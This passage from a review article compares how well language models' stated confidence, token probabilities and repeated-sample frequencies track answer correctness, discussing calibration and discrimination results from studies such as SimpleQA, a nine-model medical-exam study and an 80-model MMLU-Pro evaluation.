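Sampled frequency had a lower ECE than the confidence stated after reasoning on four of the five sets, the opposite of the 2023 ordering, but a higher ECE than the several-guess prompt on three. The paper gives two different ECE values for the several-guess prompt on each of the maths and dates sets. With the lower pair, the prompt's average ECE is 0.178, slightly better than the 0.187 for sampled frequency. With the higher pair, it is 0.246, clearly worse.

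These scores also apply to different answers, because the frequencies came from a prompt that let the model reason, unlike the several-guess prompt. On the maths problems, gpt-3.5-turbo was right 80% of the time with the reasoning prompt and 23% with the several-guess prompt. A difference in ECE between the two could therefore come from the difference in accuracy as easily as from the confidence score.

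Sampling repeated answers was more clearly useful for finding mistakes. Average AUROC was 0.730 for sampled frequency and 0.564 for confidence stated after reasoning. On the maths problems, the scores were 0.927 and 0.548. Weighting each sampled answer by its stated confidence raised average AUROC slightly, to 0.745, and lowered ECE from 0.187 to 0.148. Part of this gain probably comes from finer-grained scores, because five samples allow only six possible frequencies.

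In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with one answer each, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. They compared GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-preview and o1-mini in two plots. The first showed accuracy at each level of stated confidence. For the second, they asked every question 100 times at a temperature of 1 and plotted the accuracy of the most common answer against its share of the replies.

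Wei and colleagues found that higher stated confidence went with higher accuracy, but the models consistently overstated their confidence. Accuracy also rose with how often a model repeated the same answer, and for o1-preview the two were roughly equal. Answer frequency was therefore better calibrated than stated confidence for o1-preview, the reverse of the 2023 ordering. For the other three models, the paper says that the larger ones were better calibrated on both measures, but not which measure was closer to accuracy. It reports no ECE for either one.

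The two experiments differ in the number of samples and in how answers were grouped, which could produce such a reversal. Small samples inflate the share of the most common answer, especially on questions where the model is guessing, and SimpleQA has many of those. If a model spreads its probability evenly over ten answers, the most common one will average a share of about 0.27 in ten samples and about 0.15 in a hundred. Wei and colleagues grouped answers by exact string match, which lowers the frequencies and makes them look less overconfident.

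The choice of questions also makes stated confidence look unusually bad. Question writers had to discard any question that four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, all answered correctly. GPT-4o got only 38% of the remaining questions right and o1-preview 43%. A model that usually states 80% confidence or more will therefore look much worse calibrated here than on TriviaQA, whereas its answers can vary across repeated attempts when it doesn't know.

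Faulty reference answers may make the models look slightly more overconfident than they are. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, found noisy and incorrect labels in SimpleQA and built a cleaner set of 1,000 questions. But Wei and colleagues had estimated that SimpleQA's error rate was only about 3%, and such errors affect both scores.

### Verbalized confidence against token probabilities

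Shrivastava and colleagues made a direct comparison that the 2023 experiment lacked. For models that exposed token probabilities, they compared the probability of the chosen option with the confidence the model stated. Two of these models had been through RLHF: Llama-2-70B-Chat and OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a descendant of GPT-3. The table gives averages over the twelve sets, with the Llama base model for comparison.

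| Model | ECE, verbalized | ECE, token | AUROC, verbalized | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.295 | 0.226 | 0.541 | 0.723 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.329 | 0.352 | 0.504 | 0.717 |
| Llama-2-70B (base) | 0.272 | 0.148 | 0.548 | 0.738 |

Shrivastava and colleagues found that token probability was better than verbalized confidence on both metrics for Llama-2-70B-Chat. Tian and colleagues had found the opposite on raw ECE for the same model, on all three of their datasets. On TruthfulQA, which both studies used, Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 an ECE of 0.386 for verbalized confidence and 0.405 for sampled frequency. Shrivastava and colleagues reported 0.357 for verbalized confidence and 0.284 for token probability.

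The verbalized scores are similar, so most of the reversal comes from the scores they were compared with. One study let the model answer freely and counted ten samples, while the other offered options and read a probability. Because the answer format and the way of measuring confidence both changed, we can't tell which mattered more. The two studies' results differ less on discrimination. Even in the 2023 results, this model's sampled frequencies had a higher selective AUC than its plain verbalized score on TriviaQA and SciQ.

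The small ECE advantage of verbalized confidence for text-davinci-003 deserves little weight. The verbalized scores have an AUROC of 0.504, which is chance level. Their ECE and the model's accuracy add up to roughly 0.9 on one dataset after another, as they would if the model stated a confidence of about 0.9 for every question. Several of the MMLU subjects also have only about 100 questions, so each of the ten bins holds about ten. With so few, even a perfectly calibrated score would show an ECE of around 0.1.

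Xiong and colleagues compared token probabilities with verbalized confidence only for GPT-3, which they included as a predecessor of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In ten comparisons, using two prompts on five sets of questions, the probability of the final-answer tokens had a lower ECE than the stated number in seven and a higher AUROC in nine. They describe the advantage of methods that read token probabilities as narrow, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522. But 0.522 is barely above chance, so the lower score reflects almost no information about correctness and the higher one a little.

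Their results also show that the product of token probabilities can be badly misleading. When GPT-3 wrote out its reasoning, they multiplied the probabilities of every token in the reply, which gave a product of practically zero. The ECE was therefore equal to the model's accuracy, for example 0.676 on StrategyQA. On the maths problems with the several-guess prompt, the product had an ECE of just 0.077, but GPT-3 got only 11.5% of those problems right, so almost any very low number would have looked well calibrated.

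Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, tested short factual answers, but with a much cruder form of verbalized confidence, in which the model had to add "certain" or "uncertain" after its answer. To measure token-based confidence, they counted the model as certain if the mean log-probability of the answer's tokens passed a threshold. They chose the threshold that worked best on a labelled 20% of each dataset. Their main metric, alignment, is the share of answers that were either certain and right or uncertain and wrong.

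Four models answered Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. The two OpenAI models also answered questions about the parents of celebrities and the same questions in reverse, so that "Who is A's mother?" becomes "Name a child of B". The reversed questions are less common in training text and much harder. The last column below, which is not from the paper, shows the alignment a researcher would get by giving every answer the same label, using whichever of the two labels works better.

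| Model and questions | "Certain" or "uncertain" | Token score with threshold | Same label throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Natural Questions | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Natural Questions | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, Natural Questions | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, Natural Questions | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, parents | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
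| gpt-3.5-turbo, parents | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, children | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, children | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The token score did better in all eight comparisons. Ni and colleagues point out that its lead was larger on the less common questions about children than on those about parents (0.20 against 0.15 for gpt-3.5-turbo).

But the last column shows that labelling every answer uncertain would do almost as well as the token score on the questions about children, because the models got about 85% of them wrong. This suggests that the token score did well there largely because its threshold was fitted to labelled examples, and so reflected the base rate. The verbalized marker was not fitted this way, and the models wrote "certain" too often. On the questions about parents, the token score for gpt-3.5-turbo beats the constant label by 0.19, so it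 carried more useful information on these more common questions.

The rank correlation between each score and correctness gives a fairer comparison because it needs no threshold. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the correlation on parents was 0.58 for the token score and 0.18 for the marker, while on children it was 0.42 for the token score and 0.37 for the marker. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on children, the marker was slightly ahead, at 0.44 against 0.41. The token score still did better overall, with the higher correlation in six of the eight cases, but its lead was not wider on rare questions.

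Grading may also have exaggerated the models' overconfidence on questions about children. An answer counted as correct only if it contained the expected name. A model that named a celebrity's less famous sibling and marked the answer as certain would be graded as wrong and overconfident, even if the answer was true.

Users need labelled data to fit a threshold for the token score, which limits its use. Ni and colleagues found that the best threshold varied widely between datasets, so a threshold fitted to one kind of question may fail on another. The word "uncertain" needs no fitting, but it did worse than a constant label for all four models on Natural Questions.

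### Probabilities from a different model

In November 2023, outsiders could not see GPT-4's token probabilities, so Shrivastava and colleagues tried using another model's. They paired GPT-4's answer to each question with the probability that the Llama-2-70B base model gave to its own answer. The two answers could differ, so this probability is best understood as a measure of how difficult the question is.

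Llama's probabilities ranked GPT-4's answers slightly better than GPT-4's own stated confidence did. Selective AUC rose from 0.805 to 0.821, with gains on nine of the twelve datasets, although AUROC barely moved, from 0.650 to 0.657. Calibration was worse, with an average ECE of 0.242 compared with 0.164 for stated confidence. Llama was right 59% of the time and GPT-4 74%, so a probability that is well calibrated for Llama's answers will usually be too low for GPT-4's. On OpenbookQA, where GPT-4 was right 94% of the time, Llama's probabilities had an ECE of 0.370 and GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.038.

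Llama's borrowed probabilities had a lower ECE than GPT-4's stated confidence on law, econometrics, algebra and chemistry, the four sets on which GPT-4 was least accurate. GPT-4 still stated high confidence on these sets, while Llama's lower probabilities happened to be closer to GPT-4's actual accuracy.

Shrivastava and colleagues also combined GPT-4's stated confidence with Llama's probability. Giving Llama's probability a weight of just 0.1% did little more than order the answers that had the same stated confidence, but it raised AUROC from 0.650 to 0.692. With a 40% weight, AUROC reached 0.699 and ECE was 0.123, lower than for either score alone. They chose the 40% weight for its average performance on these same tasks, so those results slightly overstate how well the mixture works. Still, the gain from breaking ties suggests that GPT-4's stated numbers were informative but too coarse.

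### How far the two scores agree

By 2024 researchers could read token probabilities for GPT-4 itself. Kumar, Morabito and colleagues used them in *Confidence Under the Hood* (2024) to test whether a model's stated confidence follows those probabilities. The questions were multiple-choice, from five datasets on common sense and science. The researchers divided the probability of the chosen letter by the total for all the options. A second prompt then showed the model the question, the options and its answer as if another model had produced it, and asked how certain that answer was. The model chose from six phrases, which the researchers scored from 1.0 for "very certain" to 0 for "very uncertain".

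They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the answers in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. Across the five sets, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.47 for GPT-4, from 0.25 to 0.40 for text-davinci-003, and from 0.13 to 0.19 for text-davinci-002, which had instruction tuning but no RLHF. It was close to zero for an earlier GPT-3. For two small open models, Phi-2 and Zephyr-7B, it ranged from -0.14 to 0.15, and both often failed to pick one of the phrases.

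Kumar and colleagues propose a link with RLHF as a working hypothesis. The results fit it, but successive OpenAI models differed in more than their use of RLHF. GPT-4, for example, was also far more capable. Ni and colleagues found only weak correlations, from 0.13 to 0.38, between their certainty marker and the token score, even though all the models had some form of instruction tuning.

The wording of the request also matters. On CommonsenseQA, the phrases text-davinci-003 chose had a correlation of 0.40 with its token probabilities. Shrivastava and colleagues had asked the same model for a number alongside its answer on the same dataset. That number separated right from wrong answers no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.503, while the token probability had an AUROC of 0.806. It seems a model can have usable information about its answers that the number it writes doesn't reflect.

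The scores can agree, however, without being calibrated. If a model stated 0.99 whenever its token probability was 0.95, and 0.95 whenever it was 0.80, both scores would rank the answers in the same order, and both could be far too high. Disagreement doesn't show which score is wrong either. When GPT-4 answered "school" to a question about where you met your best friend since kindergarten, its token confidence was 0.99 and its stated certainty was 0.20. Only its accuracy on many such questions could show which score was closer to being right.

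### Which studies tested the 2023 claim

Tian and colleagues made a claim about calibration, comparing an RLHF-tuned model's stated confidence with the same model's probabilities. Some of these studies include one comparison that tests this claim and another that doesn't.

| Comparison | Result | Same claim as in 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues, repeated answers from gpt-3.5-turbo | Depends on the prompt for verbalized confidence | Yes, but mostly on reasoning |
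| Wei and colleagues, 100 repeated answers | Sampled frequency better for o1-preview | Yes, on factual questions |
| Shrivastava and colleagues, each model's own token probabilities | Token better for Llama-2-70B-Chat, verbalized slightly better for text-davinci-003 | Yes, but on multiple-choice questions |
| Xiong and colleagues, token probabilities of GPT-3 | Token better in most cases | No, the model was a predecessor of the RLHF-tuned ones |
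| Shrivastava and colleagues, Llama's probabilities for GPT-4's answers | Verbalized better calibrated, borrowed score slightly better at ranking | No, the probabilities came from another model |
| Ni and colleagues | Token better | No, they tested a two-way label against a fitted threshold |
| Kumar and colleagues | Weak to moderate agreement for the RLHF-tuned models | No, they measured agreement between the scores |

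None of the five studies measured the ECE of an RLHF-tuned model's own token probabilities on short, free-form factual answers. That would have been the closest test of what the 2023 abstract appears to claim.

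## Nine models on medical examination questions

The clearest reversal of the 2023 ordering comes from a medical study that used real token probabilities. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection based on the US medical licensing examination. For every model, the probability of the chosen letter separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the model's stated confidence did. The difference in calibration, the subject of Tian and colleagues' claim, was smaller and less consistent.

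### Two scores from one reply

The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-3 and Google's Gemma 2. They excluded Claude and Gemini because their interfaces didn't return token probabilities at the time. The study therefore can't show whether Claude models still differ from GPT models, as Claude 1 did in 2023.

The researchers prompted each model at temperature 0 for the letter of the correct answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, in a fixed template with no further comment. They took the number as the verbalized confidence and the probability of the letter token as the token confidence. They wanted the simplest measure an end user could obtain, so they did not divide the letter's probability by the total for all the options.

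In several earlier comparisons, the two confidence scores belonged to different answers, so a difference in accuracy could favor one of them. Here both scores come from the same reply and refer to the same letter, which avoids this problem. Grading is also simple, because the letter either matches the answer key or doesn't.

### Separating right answers from wrong ones

The table gives the AUROC of each score on the US questions. The last two columns show the letter probability that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and how often the model was right above that cut-off.

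| Model | AUROC, stated number | AUROC, letter probability | Best cut-off for letter probability | Accuracy above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 100% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 | 100% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 | 91% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 | 99% | 96% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 | 92% | 82% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 | 91% | 84% |
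| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 | 100% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 | 100% | 85% |

(The researchers rounded the cut-offs, so 100% means a value just below 1.)

Letter probabilities distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than stated confidence did, by 0.14 to 0.26. GPT-3.5's letter probabilities did this for its own answers as well as GPT-4o's stated confidence did for GPT-4o's. Both measures tended to work better in the more accurate models.

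These differences would matter to someone deciding which answers to check. A user who rechecked every GPT-4o answer below the best cut-off for letter probability would recheck about 28% of the answers and catch 87% of the mistakes. With the best cut-off for stated confidence, the user would recheck 38% and catch 74%. For GPT-3.5, the best cut-off for stated confidence would catch only 9% of the mistakes. Finding any of these cut-offs requires labelled questions, however.

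The stated numbers did badly partly because they hardly varied. The models usually gave a confidence above 80, in multiples of 5, whether they were right or wrong. The typical value was 90 for Llama 3.1 70B and 100 for GPT-3.5. The best cut-off for GPT-3.5's stated confidence was 98, which in practice separates 100 from everything below it. GPT-3.5 was above this cut-off for 95% of its right answers and 91% of its wrong ones. A score with only those two levels has an AUROC of

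(1 + 0.95 − 0.91) / 2 = 0.52

This equals the AUROC of GPT-3.5's full set of stated confidence numbers. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 0.70, which also matches the AUROC of its full set. So the stated numbers worked much like a label with only two values.

But coarseness explains only about a quarter of the gap. If the letter probability is also reduced to two levels at its best cut-off, its AUROC is still 0.83 for GPT-4o and about 0.65 for GPT-3.5. Averaged over the nine models, its lead over verbalized confidence is 0.19 with the full scores and 0.14 when both have two levels.

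### A smaller difference in calibration

The letter probability also had a better Brier score than the stated number for all nine models, though sometimes only slightly. GPT-4o scored 0.09 with the letter probability and 0.10 with the stated number. The researchers report this difference as statistically significant, although the two 95% confidence intervals overlap. GPT-4o answered 89% of the questions correctly, so a constant confidence of 0.89 would also have scored about 0.10. On this metric, its stated confidence was no more useful than knowing its overall accuracy, and its letter probability was only slightly better.

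AUROC can differ this much when the Brier scores are nearly equal because it depends only on how the answers are ranked. Suppose a model gets 89 of 100 questions right, and gives each right answer a probability of 0.999 and each wrong one 0.95. AUROC is then a perfect 1, because every right answer has a higher score than every wrong one. But the 11 mistakes each add 0.95² to the total squared error, so the Brier score is 0.11 × 0.9025, or about 0.099. A threshold between 0.95 and 0.999 would identify every mistake, but the probabilities are much too high for a model that is right 89% of the time.

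The Gemma models showed a similar pattern. When Gemma 2 9B's letter probability was above a cut-off that rounds to 100%, its answer was right only 78% of the time. Its Brier score for letter probability was 0.35, the worst of the nine models and worse than the 0.25 that a constant probability of 0.5 would get, even though its AUROC was fairly good at 0.74. Phi-3-Mini had the worst Brier score for stated confidence, 0.42, and answered only 56.5% of the questions correctly.

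Bentegeac and colleagues also measured adaptive calibration error, a variant of ECE that adjusts the bin edges to spread the answers more evenly. The error was above 0.40 for Phi-3-Mini and above 0.30 for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4o, it was below 0.10 with either score.

The letter probability almost always had the lower adaptive calibration error, but the stated number sometimes did better for the larger models. The text doesn't name those models or question sets. These exceptions still matter for the 2023 claim, which held up best for OpenAI's models. On this metric, the medical results are a less complete reversal than the AUROC values suggest.

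The study reports raw scores, without temperature scaling. A rough calculation suggests that correction with labelled data would improve the letter probability more than the stated number. Suppose each GPT-4o answer gets one of two confidences, depending on whether its score is above or below the best cut-off, and each confidence equals the model's accuracy in that group. The Brier score would then be about 0.078 with the letter probability and 0.093 with the stated number. For GPT-4, the values would be about 0.13 and 0.16. These estimates are slightly optimistic because the confidences are fitted and tested on the same answers. Still, they show that the letter probability's better discrimination can give it a clearer lead on the Brier score once its confidence level is corrected.

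### Other questions, languages and prompts

Bentegeac and colleagues repeated the test on 2,797 questions from MedMCQA, which draws on Indian medical entrance examinations, and on examination questions from mainland China (3,413), Taiwan (2,808) and France (1,079). The letter probability again separated correct from incorrect answers better than the stated number did, and it had lower Brier scores.

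On the questions from mainland China, however, the letter probabilities had an AUROC of only 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers suggest that these small models were trained on too little Chinese text. If so, letter probabilities may also be of little help in finding a model's mistakes on other subjects that its training covered poorly.

Changing the prompt made little difference. The researchers told the models that they were medical experts, asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, or first showed them three examples of correct responses. They also tried a temperature of 0.5. The examples raised the AUROC of the letter probability from 0.70 to 0.74 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.73 to 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B, but did not clearly change it for the other models.

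Asking for several guesses had reduced raw ECE most in 2023, but none of these prompts used that method. It might have lowered the models' calibration error here too, but it is less likely to have closed the gap in AUROC.

In the article's abstract, the AUROC of stated confidence ranges from 0.52 for Phi-3-Mini to 0.68 for GPT-4o, but the values in the results table are 0.51 and 0.70. The abstract's range probably comes from an earlier version, since Bentegeac and colleagues reported the same values in their July 2024 preprint, which covered seven models and used Llama 3 instead of Llama 3.1. The number of questions also differs, with 2,487 in the figure captions and 2,522 in the table.

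The researchers found no significant difference in how well the letter probability worked on basic science and clinical questions, but this comparison has a more obvious error. Several of the published confidence intervals don't contain their own estimates. For example, GPT-4's AUROC on basic science is given as 0.80 with an interval of 0.82 to 0.85. None of these errors is large enough to change which score did better in the main comparison.

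### Why single-letter answers favor token probabilities

A single-letter answer puts the model's whole choice into one token, so length and wording don't distort its probability. If the model gives C a probability of 0.60, most of the remaining 0.40 usually goes to the other letters, each of which stands for a different claim that the examiners consider plausible.

The template in this study also made the model give its answer letter before any explanation, so the researchers could read the probability at the point where the model chose between the options. Stated confidence doesn't benefit comparably from the multiple-choice format, since models tend to write values above 80 with or without a list of options.

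In a secondary analysis, Bentegeac and colleagues computed perplexity, which combines the probabilities of all the tokens in a reply. For every model, perplexity separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the letter probability did. For Llama 3.1 70B, AUROC was 0.77 with perplexity and 0.84 with the letter alone. Most of the words in the reply template are nearly certain whatever the answer is, and the probability of writing "90" rather than "95" as the confidence number gives little information about whether the letter is right. Shannon entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible letters, did about as well as the letter probability, and both had an AUROC of 0.87 for GPT-4o.

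A newer study of clinical questions fits this explanation, because its token scores covered whole responses. In *Different Questions, Different Models*, Testoni and Calixto (2025) tested ten open models on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from eleven medical specialties. The models included four versions of Llama 3, two reasoning models and two models trained further on biomedical text. They presented the work at EACL in March 2026 as *Mind the Gap*.

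Testoni and Calixto prompted the models for a concise answer that started with the chosen letter in square brackets. They then computed the average token probability of the response and the negative log likelihood of the full sequence. They compared both with semantic entropy, which here measured how often ten sampled responses chose different options. They shuffled the options before each sample to reduce any bias towards a particular position.

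Semantic entropy was much better than the two token scores on both calibration and discrimination. In a version of the experiment run at temperature 1, it had an AUROC of 0.87 and an ECE of 0.04 for Llama 3.1 70B, and an AUROC of 0.81 and an ECE of 0.05 for Llama 3.1 8B. The token scores were generally weak, though full-sequence likelihood did relatively well for one reasoning model, s1.1-32B.

Averaging token probabilities over a whole response can almost completely hide the model's uncertainty about the answer letter. Suppose the other 29 tokens in a 30-token response have an average probability of 0.95. Lowering the letter's probability from 0.99 to 0.60 lowers the response's average only from 0.951 to 0.938. Ordinary variation in the explanation's wording could easily mask that difference. Testoni and Calixto found that using the lowest token probability in the response made little difference,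 probably because an explanation also contains many uncertain word choices.

Testoni and Calixto took their scores from different tokens than Bentegeac and colleagues did, so the two results don't contradict each other, even though one study found token scores weak and the other found them strong. Testoni and Calixto's result also doesn't show that stated confidence is better. They list confidence elicitation among their methods when they discuss the study's limitations, but write in an appendix that they left it out because earlier work had found it unreliable.

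They also tried to detect doubt in the text of two reasoning models, s1.1-32B and DeepSeek-R1-70B. They counted the tokens, questions and occurrences of "Wait" in the reasoning, then fitted a regression to predict correctness from these counts. On common specialties, the regression predicted correctness better than the token scores and almost as well as semantic entropy. However, it was trained on labelled answers to 40% of the questions, while the token scores used no labels.

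### How more recent models state their confidence

The models in the main study date from 2024 or earlier, and later ones may be better at expressing their confidence as numbers. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six proprietary models on 100 MedMCQA questions from each of 20 specialties. Each model explained and gave its answer, then rated its confidence from 0 to 100 in response to a second prompt that repeated the question and answer.

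The table gives each model's average accuracy and ECE across the specialties. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the model's error rate, which is the ECE it would have had if it had always stated 100% confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE if always 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
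| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 had about half the calibration error of GPT-4o. Higher accuracy explains some of GPT-5's improvement but less of Claude's, whose accuracy was only about three percentage points above GPT-4o's. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model, but its ECE was almost the same as if it had stated 100% confidence on every question.

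The low values in the table are probably a little too high. Boie and colleagues computed ECE separately for each specialty, with only 100 questions in each, so chance adds some error. At 90% accuracy, even perfectly calibrated confidences would have an ECE of about 0.02 if all the answers fell into one bin and about 0.04 if they were spread evenly over three. Much of the error measured for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 could therefore be noise.

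Averaged over the six models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, which also had the lowest accuracy. Boie and colleagues conclude that an overall figure can hide risks in particular specialties. The small samples exaggerate these differences. For Gemini 2.5, the standard deviation of accuracy across specialties was 3.3 points, and chance alone would produce about 3.0. For GPT-4o it was 6.5 points, well above the 3.5 expected from chance, so at least some of the variation between specialties is real.

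GPT-4o's calibration error was below 0.10 on the US questions and 0.127 here, but the results aren't directly comparable because this study used different questions, a different way of forming bins and a two-stage prompt. The second prompt was also confusing, since it asked the model to rate the "uncertainty" of the answer on a scale where 100 meant definitely certain. Two-stage prompts had sometimes raised ECE in 2023, so the prompt may account for some of the difference.

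Boie and colleagues found evidence that some newer models state better calibrated confidences on medical questions. But they did not measure token probabilities, so their results don't show whether stated confidences are better calibrated than the models' letter probabilities. They also report no AUROC, so a doctor can't tell from the low ECE of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 how well a lower stated confidence would identify those models' wrong answers.

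## Answers with written reasoning and long answers

Tian and colleagues tested only short factual answers, not long answers or problems that take several steps of reasoning. Later results are mixed. In the largest comparison, token confidence usually had the lower ECE, but verbalized confidence usually separated right answers from wrong ones better. In most studies, asking the model again and checking whether it reaches the same answer worked better than either method.

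### Which tokens to score

When a model explains its reasoning before it answers, researchers have to choose which tokens to score. They often take the geometric mean over the whole response, and the longer the response, the less that score reflects doubt about the answer. Suppose a response has 200 tokens, one of which is the answer letter, and the natural log-probabilities of the other 199 add up to −10. With the letter at a probability of 1, and then at 0.5, the score is

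exp((−10 + ln 1) / 200) ≈ 0.951

exp((−10 + ln 0.5) / 200) ≈ 0.948

Even if the answer letter has a probability of only 0.1, the score is 0.940. Slightly less predictable wording lowers the score about as much. If the log probabilities of the other tokens add up to −12, a model that is certain of its letter scores 0.942. So the score mostly measures how predictable the prose is.

The plain product halves when the letter's probability does, but at this length it is practically zero either way.

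Scoring the letter alone avoids both problems but creates another. By the time the model writes the letter, its explanation has usually determined the answer. A model might conclude C in six attempts out of ten and still give C a probability of 0.99 at the end of each of those six, because the explanation already supports C. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found that letter probabilities were concentrated on one option in two families of reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral. In DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, which compare several options in their written reasoning, the probabilities were more spread out and calibration was much better. The researchers suspect differences in training but could not test this.

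### Eighty models on MMLU-Pro

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with 12,032 multiple-choice questions. One prompt asked for a short step-by-step explanation, an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. It also told the model to hedge its wording if it was unsure. The researchers took three scores from each reply:

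- **Stated number.** The confidence from 0 to 100.
- **Token score.** The geometric mean over the whole reply, as in the 200-token example.
- **Hedging score.** A second model, Llama 4 Maverick, read the question and the reply with the number removed, and rated how certain the reply sounded.

The paper mainly concludes that the hedging score did best. The table shows some of the models. Its last row, which is not from the paper, averages 67 models and variants that have all three scores.

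| Model | Accuracy | ECE, number | ECE, token | ECE, hedging | AUROC, number | AUROC, token | AUROC, hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.176 | 0.074 | 0.166 | 0.748 | 0.684 | 0.748 |
| GPT-4o | 72.6% | 0.208 | 0.125 | 0.194 | 0.706 | 0.646 | 0.728 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.5% | 0.177 | 0.091 | 0.162 | 0.721 | 0.707 | 0.744 |
| Grok 3 | 77.4% | 0.081 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.790 | 0.703 | 0.774 |
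| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.2% | 0.165 | 0.153 | 0.183 | 0.712 | 0.615 | 0.729 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.7% | 0.320 | 0.363 | 0.299 | 0.712 | 0.572 | 0.732 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.2% | 0.119 | – | 0.118 | 0.755 | – | 0.747 |
| Average of 67 | – | 0.324 | 0.292 | 0.250 | 0.659 | 0.640 | 0.737 |

Leaving hedging aside, the token score had the lower ECE for 47 of the 67 models, and the stated number had the higher AUROC for 45. Both results held for all five GPT models with token probabilities. In 2023, by contrast, the GPT models' stated numbers had lower raw ECE than sampled frequency in every comparison, but their lead in ranking was much less consistent.

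The token score's lower ECE is weak evidence that it tracks correctness. GPT-4.1 was right 79.1% of the time. If both its scores were too high throughout, the token score averaged about 0.87 and the stated number about 0.97. The token score was closer to the model's accuracy because it was lower, and its level depends largely on how predictable the model's prose is. By the same calculation, Qwen3-8B's token score averaged about 0.95 while the model was right only 58.7% of the time, so the token score had a worse ECE than the stated number.

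The AUROC result doesn't contradict the medical study by Bentegeac and colleagues, who used the probability of the answer letter alone. Tao and colleagues averaged that probability with those of the tokens in the explanation and the digits of the stated confidence.

A model's accuracy was a poor guide to the calibration of its stated confidence. GPT-4.1 was slightly more accurate than Grok 3, but its stated confidence had twice the ECE. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that the most accurate of 15 frontier models was not the best calibrated, and that several models had a worse Brier score than the benchmark's random baseline. The study did not use token probabilities, so its results don't show whether they are better calibrated than stated confidence.

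### Why the hedging score looked so good

Some of the hedging score's lead comes from badly formatted replies. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in its family, answered only 24.8% of the questions correctly, yet its hedging score had an AUROC of 0.763, higher than GPT-4.1's 0.748 and Qwen3-32B's 0.705. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of how sure they were. The second model tended to rate such replies as uncertain, and many of them were wrong, which raised the AUROC even though these ratings reflected failures to follow instructions.

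The second model's ratings may also have depended on whether the answers seemed correct. It was given the question and the full explanation, and in the main test it answered 78.7% of the questions correctly. It was told to rate only how certain the reply sounded, but an obvious mistake in the explanation could still have lowered its rating. The researchers checked that it rated phrases such as "almost certain" higher than "unlikely", but they used sentences about everyday matters whose truth it couldn't determine, so the check couldn't show whether mistakes lowered its ratings.

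The hedging score's lead nearly disappears among more accurate models. Across 27 models and variants that answered more than 70% of the questions correctly, the hedging score had an average AUROC of 0.741 and an average ECE of 0.139, compared with 0.733 and 0.144 for the stated number. A user of a strong model would gain little from using a second model to score the hedges.

Tao and colleagues also discarded an average of 17% of the replies because they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence. For Qwen3-0.6B, they discarded up to 5,000 replies. Reasoning models often ran out of tokens before they answered, which probably happened more on hard questions. Discarding those replies may help explain how Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small model, reached an accuracy of 80.1%, above GPT-4.1's. Comparisons between models are therefore less reliable than comparisons between different scores for the same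 model.

### Post-training and reasoning in Qwen3

Tao and colleagues report that post-training improved all three scores in Qwen3, with lower ECE and higher AUROC, but their full results only partly support this. If true, the finding would conflict with the 2023 study's premise that tuning makes a model's own probabilities less reliable. The table compares each base model with its post-trained version, without the extended reasoning mode.

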